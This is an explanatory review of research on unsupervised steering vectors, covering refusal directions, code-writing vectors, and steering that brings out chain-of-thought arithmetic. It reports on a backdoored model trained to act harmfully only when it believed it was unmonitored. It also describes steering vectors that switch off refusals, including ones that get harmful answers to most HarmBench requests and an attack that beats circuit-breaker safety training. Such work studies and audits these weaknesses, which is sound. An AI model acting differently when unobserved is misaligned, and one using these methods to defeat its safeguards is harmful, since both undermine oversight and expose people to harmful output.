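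The averages are better evidence. The mean similarity between pairs of Mack's vectors was 0.36, ignoring sign. If every vector were one shared direction plus the same amount of independent noise, each would have a similarity of 0.6 to the shared direction, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Averaging all 240 would cancel nearly all the noise. Scaled to the same length as the others, the average would push about 1.7 times as far along the shared direction as a typical vector, so it should work better than all of them. It did work better than the typical vector, but clearly worse than the best. Perhaps a vector can push too far along the shared direction. If not, the best vectors must contain something useful that the average lacks.

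The similarities also varied too much for this simple explanation. If all the vectors were equally noisy, nearly every pair in 4,096 dimensions would have a similarity within a few hundredths of 0.36, but Mack found a standard deviation of 0.19. Some vectors may be noisier than others, or they may fall into groups. Mack called his evidence suggestive and didn't consider the question settled.

Later work suggests that refusal is controlled by more than one direction but fewer than hundreds. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used optimization to search for directions that control refusal both when added and when removed. In every model they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions, meaning sets of up to five orthogonal directions whose positive mixtures also control refusal. They also showed that removing one direction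 can change how strongly another, orthogonal to it, appears in later layers. They still found several directions when they required them not to affect each other in this way. On Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together worked better than removing the single direction computed from averages.

Several directions matter even under removal, which counts against the "one primary" half of Mack's hypothesis. This also makes his count of 240 look high for separate mechanisms. He checked how similar his vectors were, but not whether they were independent in the stricter sense.

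In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions that cause refusal, using different kinds of request, such as unsafe, incomplete or impossible ones. The typical similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse, for instance by citing a policy or asking for missing information. Mack had a similar impression of his 240 vectors, which all seemed to produce the same helpful assistant with slight variations, as if he were sampling repeatedly from one model.

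This is what you would expect if many directions feed into the same later computation. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found direct evidence of such convergence. Refusal vectors from different steering methods, applied at the same layer, worked through interchangeable circuits.

### Eight hundred ways to write code

Other behaviors can also have many steering vectors. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Goldman-Wetzler and Turner (2024) began with a vector from Mack's April method that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python, even when asked how to build a bomb. They then trained new vectors to reproduce its effect on the target layer while staying orthogonal to it and to one another. More than 800 of these also made the model write code. After about the thousandth, most produced refusals or compliance instead.

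The new vectors had to be much longer than the original. When the researchers shortened some of them to the original's length, the model refused again. The reason may be that later layers respond to a single "code" direction. Hundreds of orthogonal vectors can each have a small component along that direction, and each needs extra length to push far enough along it.

Averaging the vectors did not reliably preserve the effect. The average of the first 20 gave an ordinary refusal with no code, the average of the first three made the model comply with the bomb question in prose, and the average of the first two sometimes gave code and sometimes a refusal. If each vector worked by pushing far enough along the code direction, their average would work too, because the components along that direction don't cancel. Later layers must be responding to these vectors in some less linear way.

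Goldman-Wetzler and Turner offered two hypotheses but weren't confident in either. The first is that the model might store a common concept like code in several places, so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with everything else it is representing. That would fit their finding that code and compliance had many more equivalent vectors than two rarer behaviors, answering as an alien species and posing a science problem. However, 800 copies seems like far more than the model would need. The second is that the vectors are adversarial, meaning they exploit activations that never occur in normal use. The vectors' great length supports this, although the search didn't penalize length and might have found shorter ones if it had. The researchers suggested having the model write code normally and checking whether any of the vectors show up strongly in its activations.

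These vectors therefore give only limited support to the idea of many refusal directions. The researchers required them to be exactly orthogonal, and averaging them destroyed their effect. Mack's December training also pushed vectors apart but let the finished ones overlap, and the average of his 240 vectors worked better than a typical single vector.

### What the count means for safety training

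Mack thinks the number of directions matters for security. Some safety training teaches a model to treat harmful examples differently from harmless ones, possibly by acting only on the direction that separates the two most clearly. An attacker who can edit activations could then use one of the others. Mack's December method succeeded 62% of the time against a Mistral model hardened by representation rerouting, a form of circuit breaking, while an earlier attack on the model's internal activations succeeded 6.2% of the time. We would expect a result like this if Mack is right, but the experiment did not establish that leftover directions were the reason.

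### Choosing the behavior in advance

An unsupervised search is an awkward way to get a specific behavior you already have in mind. Dunefsky calls the lack of supervision "a double-edged sword" because the search may turn up behaviors you would never have looked for but isn't guaranteed to find the one you want. In Mack's April run, only two of the 32 vectors switched off refusal.

The alternative Dunefsky describes also needs only one training prompt, but the experimenter supplies a target reply and optimizes a vector to make that reply more probable, or to make the usual refusal less probable. On Gemma-2-2B-it, the best of 24 such vectors produced harmful answers to 96.9% of HarmBench requests, but results varied widely with the training prompt, and only three of the 24 exceeded 70%. The experimenter still has to train several vectors and choose among them, though the choice is easier than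 in an unsupervised search because the experimenter knows what counts as success. For the Llama vector that reached 93.1%, Dunefsky could judge the settings by reading replies to a handful of validation prompts.

These vectors also bear on how many directions there are. Vectors trained on different prompts had very low similarity to one another, but in the refusal experiments, mixtures of two of them did as well on the training objective as the originals. In this respect they resemble the cones of Wollschläger and colleagues more than the code vectors, which stopped working when averaged.

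Dunefsky also tried the method on a model that others had trained to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The best vector, trained on a single prompt where the model behaved well, made it choose the harmful action on 93.4% of such prompts. Subtracting the vector made it choose the harmless action on 83.4% of the prompts where it would otherwise have chosen the harmful one. But Dunefsky knew which action was harmful and could use it as the target. For cases where nobody knows what to target, Mack had suggested running an unsupervised search on a few prompts to see what behaviors come up, then using labeled examples to build a better vector for any that look important.

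## Did it find abilities and modes that nobody had planted?

Mack's search made a small model write out its working for arithmetic problems when it would otherwise have guessed the answers. Nobody had trained the model to hide this ability, and it could almost certainly do the working already. The search also found odder modes, such as muddled arithmetic in Portuguese and sums that drifted into detective stories. These are harder to interpret because the steering itself may have created them.

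### Step-by-step working on a prompt that invites a guess

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out its working step by step before answering, is a standard example of an ability that researchers brought out by changing the prompt. Mack wanted to see whether a search could have found it if nobody had known to ask for it. He used Qwen-1.8B Base, this time without planting anything in it. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it tends to copy the pattern in its prompt. Mack's prompt contained one solved problem, a=6+2 and b=3+7, with only "The answer is 80" as the reply, followed by an unsolved one, a=5+6 and b=2+7. This led the model to answer immediately, and it was right only 11% of the time on problems of the same form with other numbers.

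Of the 32 vectors Mack trained on this prompt, seven (22%) produced step-by-step working. With vector 5, the model first wrongly answered 80, which was the answer to the solved example. It then wrote "Explain how we arrive at this answer", worked out that a was 11 and b was 9, and multiplied them to get 99. On another problem, with a=8+2 and b=9+1, it did not guess first and wrote the whole calculation on one line. Vector 5 raised accuracy on the test problems from 11% to 63%.

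This behavior was much easier to find than the planted slogans. If each vector independently has a 22% chance of producing it, 13 vectors are enough to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. A behavior that turns up 1% of the time would require 299 vectors.

Mack measured accuracy with a simple text match, described in a footnote to *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*. A completion counted as correct if it contained "answer is" followed by the right product, "A:" followed by the right product, or the full multiplication with its result. The completion that began with 80 and ended with 99 therefore counted as correct. So 63% is the share of problems on which the model reached the right product somewhere in its completion, and its first answer may have been right less often. The match would also miss a correct answer written without spaces, such as "11*9=99". Mack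 gave an accuracy only for vector 5, so it is unclear how well the other six generalize.

He also didn't report how random vectors did on this task. That omission matters because random vectors helped in Roger's later experiments when the prompt told the model to do arithmetic like a toddler. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance can stop a model from following a prompt that makes it perform badly.

### Portuguese, geometry and a detective story

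Mack also trained steering adapters, which make the push depend on the token, on a version of the problem with no solved example. One adapter made the model respond in Portuguese. Given a=8+2 and b=9+1, it explained that a*b means adding the two numbers and answered 17 instead of 100. The Portuguese carried over to other problems, but the model went wrong in a different way each time:

| Problem | Model's answer | Correct answer |
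|---|---|---|
| a=8+2, b=9+1 | 17 | 100 |
| a=1+2, b=5+3 | −24 | 24 |
| a=3+3, b=9+1 | 12 | 60 |
| a=2+8, b=8+3 | 10 | 110 |

In all four transcripts, the model misread a and b as the first number in each sum, so for 8+2 and 9+1 it used 8 and 9. It then added them or put them into a formula it had made up. Mack listed the adapter under "capability discovery", but it brought out a language and this misreading without making the model better at the task.

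In the backdoor experiment, a few "hybrid reasoning" vectors made the Chat model mix the arithmetic with another subject. With vector 10, the output introduced information about two suspects, correctly computed 11 and 9, and then listed clues about a red shirt and a white hat. With vector 14, the model tried to find the points where two lines intersect and began a dot product. With vector 31, the output said that *a* was a type of citrus fruit. Other vectors produced chemical concentrations and street directions. Mack compared these completions to dreams and thought they might offer hints about the model's internals, though he doubted that they were fully coherent personas.

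A more mundane possibility is that the vector changed only a few words near the start of the working, and the model then continued in the ordinary way from an odd beginning. Mack had fine-tuned the model to begin its working with "First, we get the values of a and b". All five hybrids he printed begin with "First, we get the", but continue with words like "directions" or "information about the two suspects". Mack could have checked this explanation by giving the unsteered model the same opening words. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in steering vectors trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning in base models. The vector in the last layer worked mainly by substituting tokens at the very start of the reply.

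Mack's impression in *Deep Causal Transcoding* was that larger models are better at rationalizing why they are talking about whatever concept a vector has activated. In an example he called cherry-picked, a "music theory" vector led Qwen1.5-32B-Chat to give convincing musical interpretations of "bomb" and "identity theft". If that impression is right, fluent output from a large model is weak evidence that a mode existed before steering.

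Another researcher later tried a broader search on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. Each of 20 runs trained adapters in all 48 layers to move the model's word probabilities away from their normal values. A second term in the objective rewarded confident predictions, because without it the text collapsed into gibberish. The researcher then averaged the difference in activations between the adapted and original models to get one steering vector per layer. A Gemini model described how the adapters and the vectors each changed the text, and the two descriptions matched closely in five of the 20 runs. Three of those five gave clean, adjustable behaviors: asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy.

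The other two vectors had less clear effects. One made the model present itself as an AI more often, but didn't generalize well. The other seemed to add a third character to conversations, and when the researcher subtracted it, the model wrote alliterative, poetic text, so a single vector can evidently combine several behaviors. In another run, the adapters made the model rude almost everywhere, but the extracted vectors could not reproduce this. That fits Mack's expectation that adapters can produce behaviors that no fixed vector can, although his own adapters changed only one layer.

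### A cheaper search that finds the same ability

The closest later test of the chain-of-thought result replaces Mack's optimization with its linear approximation. For a very small push $\theta$, the change at the target layer is roughly $J\theta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian between the two layers. The squared size of the change is then

$$\|\Delta(\theta)\|^2\approx\theta^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\theta$$

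and the directions that make it largest are the top right singular vectors of $J$. Omar Ayyub's post *Power Steering* (2026) describes how to find them without writing out the whole matrix. The procedure starts with a random vector, multiplies it by $J^{\top}J$, rescales it and repeats. Each round multiplies the component along each singular vector by the square of its singular value, so the strongest direction soon dominates. A direction with twice the singular value of another gains on it fourfold per round, or about a thousandfold in five rounds. Five rounds were enough in Ayyub's tests, at a cost of about 15 passes through the model for each pair of layers. That is cheap enough to try every pair.

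Ayyub used Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same kind of arithmetic, again with a prompt that led the model to copy the pattern of the examples. Unsteered, it got about 6% right. He searched all 378 pairs of layers, and the best vector, with layer 7 as the source and layer 25 as the target, raised accuracy to 90%. He then tested it and a second vector, from layers 9 and 18, on other problems. The table gives the accuracies to the nearest whole percentage:

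| Problems | Unsteered | Layers 7 and 25 | Layers 9 and 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompt | 8% | 80% | 83% |
| Two-digit addition | 0% | 71% | 69% |
| Three variables | 6% | 85% | 90% |
| Chained operations | 11% | 84% | 90% |
| Easy word problems | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Hard word problems | 79% | 68% | 54% |

The best vector scored 80% on similar problems in this test, down from 90%. Some drop is normal after picking the best of many candidates, because the top score is usually partly due to luck.

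The unsteered model already solved 79% of the hard word problems and 97.5% of direct multiplications. It could calculate well, but on the variable problems it copied the examples instead. Ayyub suggested that the vectors may just help the model parse that format. They made it worse at hard word problems, possibly because he had tuned their length for the variable problems. Ayyub sampled the model's tokens with some randomness. When the steered model always took the most probable token instead, it sometimes went back to guessing.

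Mack was too pessimistic, at least about chain of thought, when he concluded in 2024 that a linear calculation of this kind would not be enough. Differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Mack looked at the first few directions for the bomb question on Qwen-1.8B, whereas Ayyub had a newer model, a different task and hundreds of layer pairs to choose from. Mack's own December results had already weakened his claim, because the linear method with a random projection came close to his best method at finding a vector that made a chat model comply with harmful requests. He still had the impression that the linear method missed many of the more interesting vectors, such as the music theory one.

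### How do both methods compare with supervised steering?

Ayyub and Strand tested Power Steering, CAA and Mack's April method, which they call MELBO, on Qwen3-14B, using seven of Anthropic's tests for risky tendencies in advanced AI. Power Steering and MELBO, the two unsupervised methods, steered the model more strongly than CAA and transferred better from one test to another. Power Steering nearly matched MELBO when the researchers measured the probabilities of the first answer token, but MELBO had a modest advantage when a language model judged longer sampled replies.

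Ayyub's post describes an earlier comparison on two sets of multiple-choice questions, about accepting correction and about self-preservation. CAA used 150 prompts, whereas MELBO and the basic form of Power Steering each used one. But the unsupervised methods each produced 12 vectors, and Ayyub chose the best after seeing how they did on the evaluation questions. Ayyub apparently made no such selection for CAA, so the comparison favors the unsupervised methods. CAA never stopped the model from choosing an answer, while strong steering with the other two methods often did. With every method, the model still didn't give the intended answer to many questions, even when its typical answer shifted.

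Power Steering worked best on what Ayyub calls decision forks, prompts that leave the model balanced between two behaviors, such as complying and refusing. On code and stories it mostly changed style and formatting. An exception came when Ayyub asked Qwen3-8B for a letter from a Victorian lighthouse keeper to an estranged daughter. One vector made the model refuse and recommend a mental health professional, though not every time, and sometimes the refusal became part of the keeper's narration. Nothing in the request called for a refusal, so the vector did more than tip an existing balance. Ayyub pointed out that refusal may be such a common direction in the model that it is easy to hit by accident.

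### Does steering reveal behavior or create it?

One commenter on the April post objected that the search can leave the manifold, meaning the set of activations that real inputs produce. A vector found outside it might show how the network could be made to work, but little about how it works now. The commenter compared this to the difference between the code a program actually runs and the code it would run if someone tampered with its memory. Auditors should care about this difference because a mode that no prompt can reach is dangerous mainly if an attacker can edit the model's activations.

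Other commenters proposed ways to stay closer to normal activations. One was to fit a Gaussian distribution to the model's activations and keep the steered ones in its high-probability region. Another was to look for a text prompt that has the same effect as the vector. The original objector thought the prompt search was a weak test, since a search over text is very flexible, and granted that vectors could be useful even outside the normal range of activations. Restricting the search to normal activations could also make it miss a backdoor, because the trigger may produce activations that no clean prompt does.

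Another commenter worried that optimization could create behaviors that the network didn't already have. By optimizing a network's numerical input, researchers can make even a randomly initialized network output a chosen fact, so the output doesn't prove that the fact was stored in the network. The commenter still expected that most of Mack's steered behaviors already existed in the model, because his search maximizes only the size of a change and any behavior is a side effect. The recovered backdoors were further evidence, since Mack had planted them himself. But the commenter wanted someone to measure how often the method brings out existing behaviors.

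The point about side effects is convincing for chain of thought. The search used no correct answers, and one fixed vector led the model to the right product for many pairs of numbers, so the arithmetic must have come from the model's weights. Using an answer key to choose the best vector, even from 4,000 candidates, adds only about 12 bits of information, far too little to encode the answers. Sinii and colleagues' results also support this. Their vectors account for a large part of the improvement that base models get from full training in reasoning, though their search did have a target.

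For the Portuguese adapter and the hybrids, the same argument shows much less. The model must already have known Portuguese and the style of a detective story, but it may never have combined either with this kind of arithmetic until Mack steered it. The backdoors show that the search can find real behaviors, not that everything it finds is real. Running the steered model on many inputs, as Mack recommended, rules out flukes, but a mode can appear every time, as Portuguese did with that adapter, and still be a product of the steering.

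Ayyub tried to measure how natural his chain-of-thought vectors were. He ran the model without steering and measured how much of the output from one part of the source layer, at the last token, lay along the steering direction. On arithmetic prompts like the training one, the output along the best vector's direction was 3.68 times as strong as along random directions. On non-mathematical prompts, it was 0.60 times as strong. Another singular vector from the same source layer, which didn't improve accuracy, had a ratio of 0.34 on the arithmetic prompts. This test resembles the one Goldman-Wetzler and Turner had proposed for their code vectors, and it is the best direct evidence that one of these directions has a role in normal processing.

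The evidence is limited, though. In a space of about 2,000 dimensions, a vector's component along a random direction is only around a fiftieth of the vector's length, so a component 3.68 times as large is still less than a tenth. Ayyub measured the component's size and ignored its sign, so the model might normally have been using the opposite direction. The second vector helped about as much on most of the variable problems, but the component along it was 2.18 times the random level on arithmetic and 5.37 times on non-mathematical prompts. Ayyub thought this vector might represent a general question-answering mode.

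A direction with a large effect also may not be a meaningful one. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured how sensitive a model's behavior is to changing a CAA vector along different directions. Keeping only the part of the vector that lay in the most sensitive directions reversed the intended behavior in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. This shows that directions with a strong influence on a behavior can be poor guides to the concept behind it. It doesn't refute Mack's principle, because it concerns sensitivity in a chosen behavior, whereas his search measures change at a later layer.

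### Who has used the method?

One commenter on the April post called unsupervised steering the most promising new idea they had seen in a while. A commenter on the December post suggested looking for "truth-serum" vectors, which would make an AI agent admit to misconduct without making innocent agents confess.

Most of the later work has tested the method, used it as a baseline or adapted it. Roger compared it with random noise, Qin and colleagues built on it to look for backdoor triggers, and Ayyub and Strand replaced its optimizer. Their version took about half an hour on eight A100 GPUs to map every pair of layers in Qwen3-8B for one prompt. *Iterative Matrix Steering*, a post about a different steering technique, calls Mack's April work foundational but argues that fixed vectors struggle with structural tasks because they apply the same push regardless of the token's context. A reviewer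 on the forum liked the April post, found the idea simple and original, and thought it basically worked, but added, "I have not, in practice, seen MELBO used that much, which is a shame."
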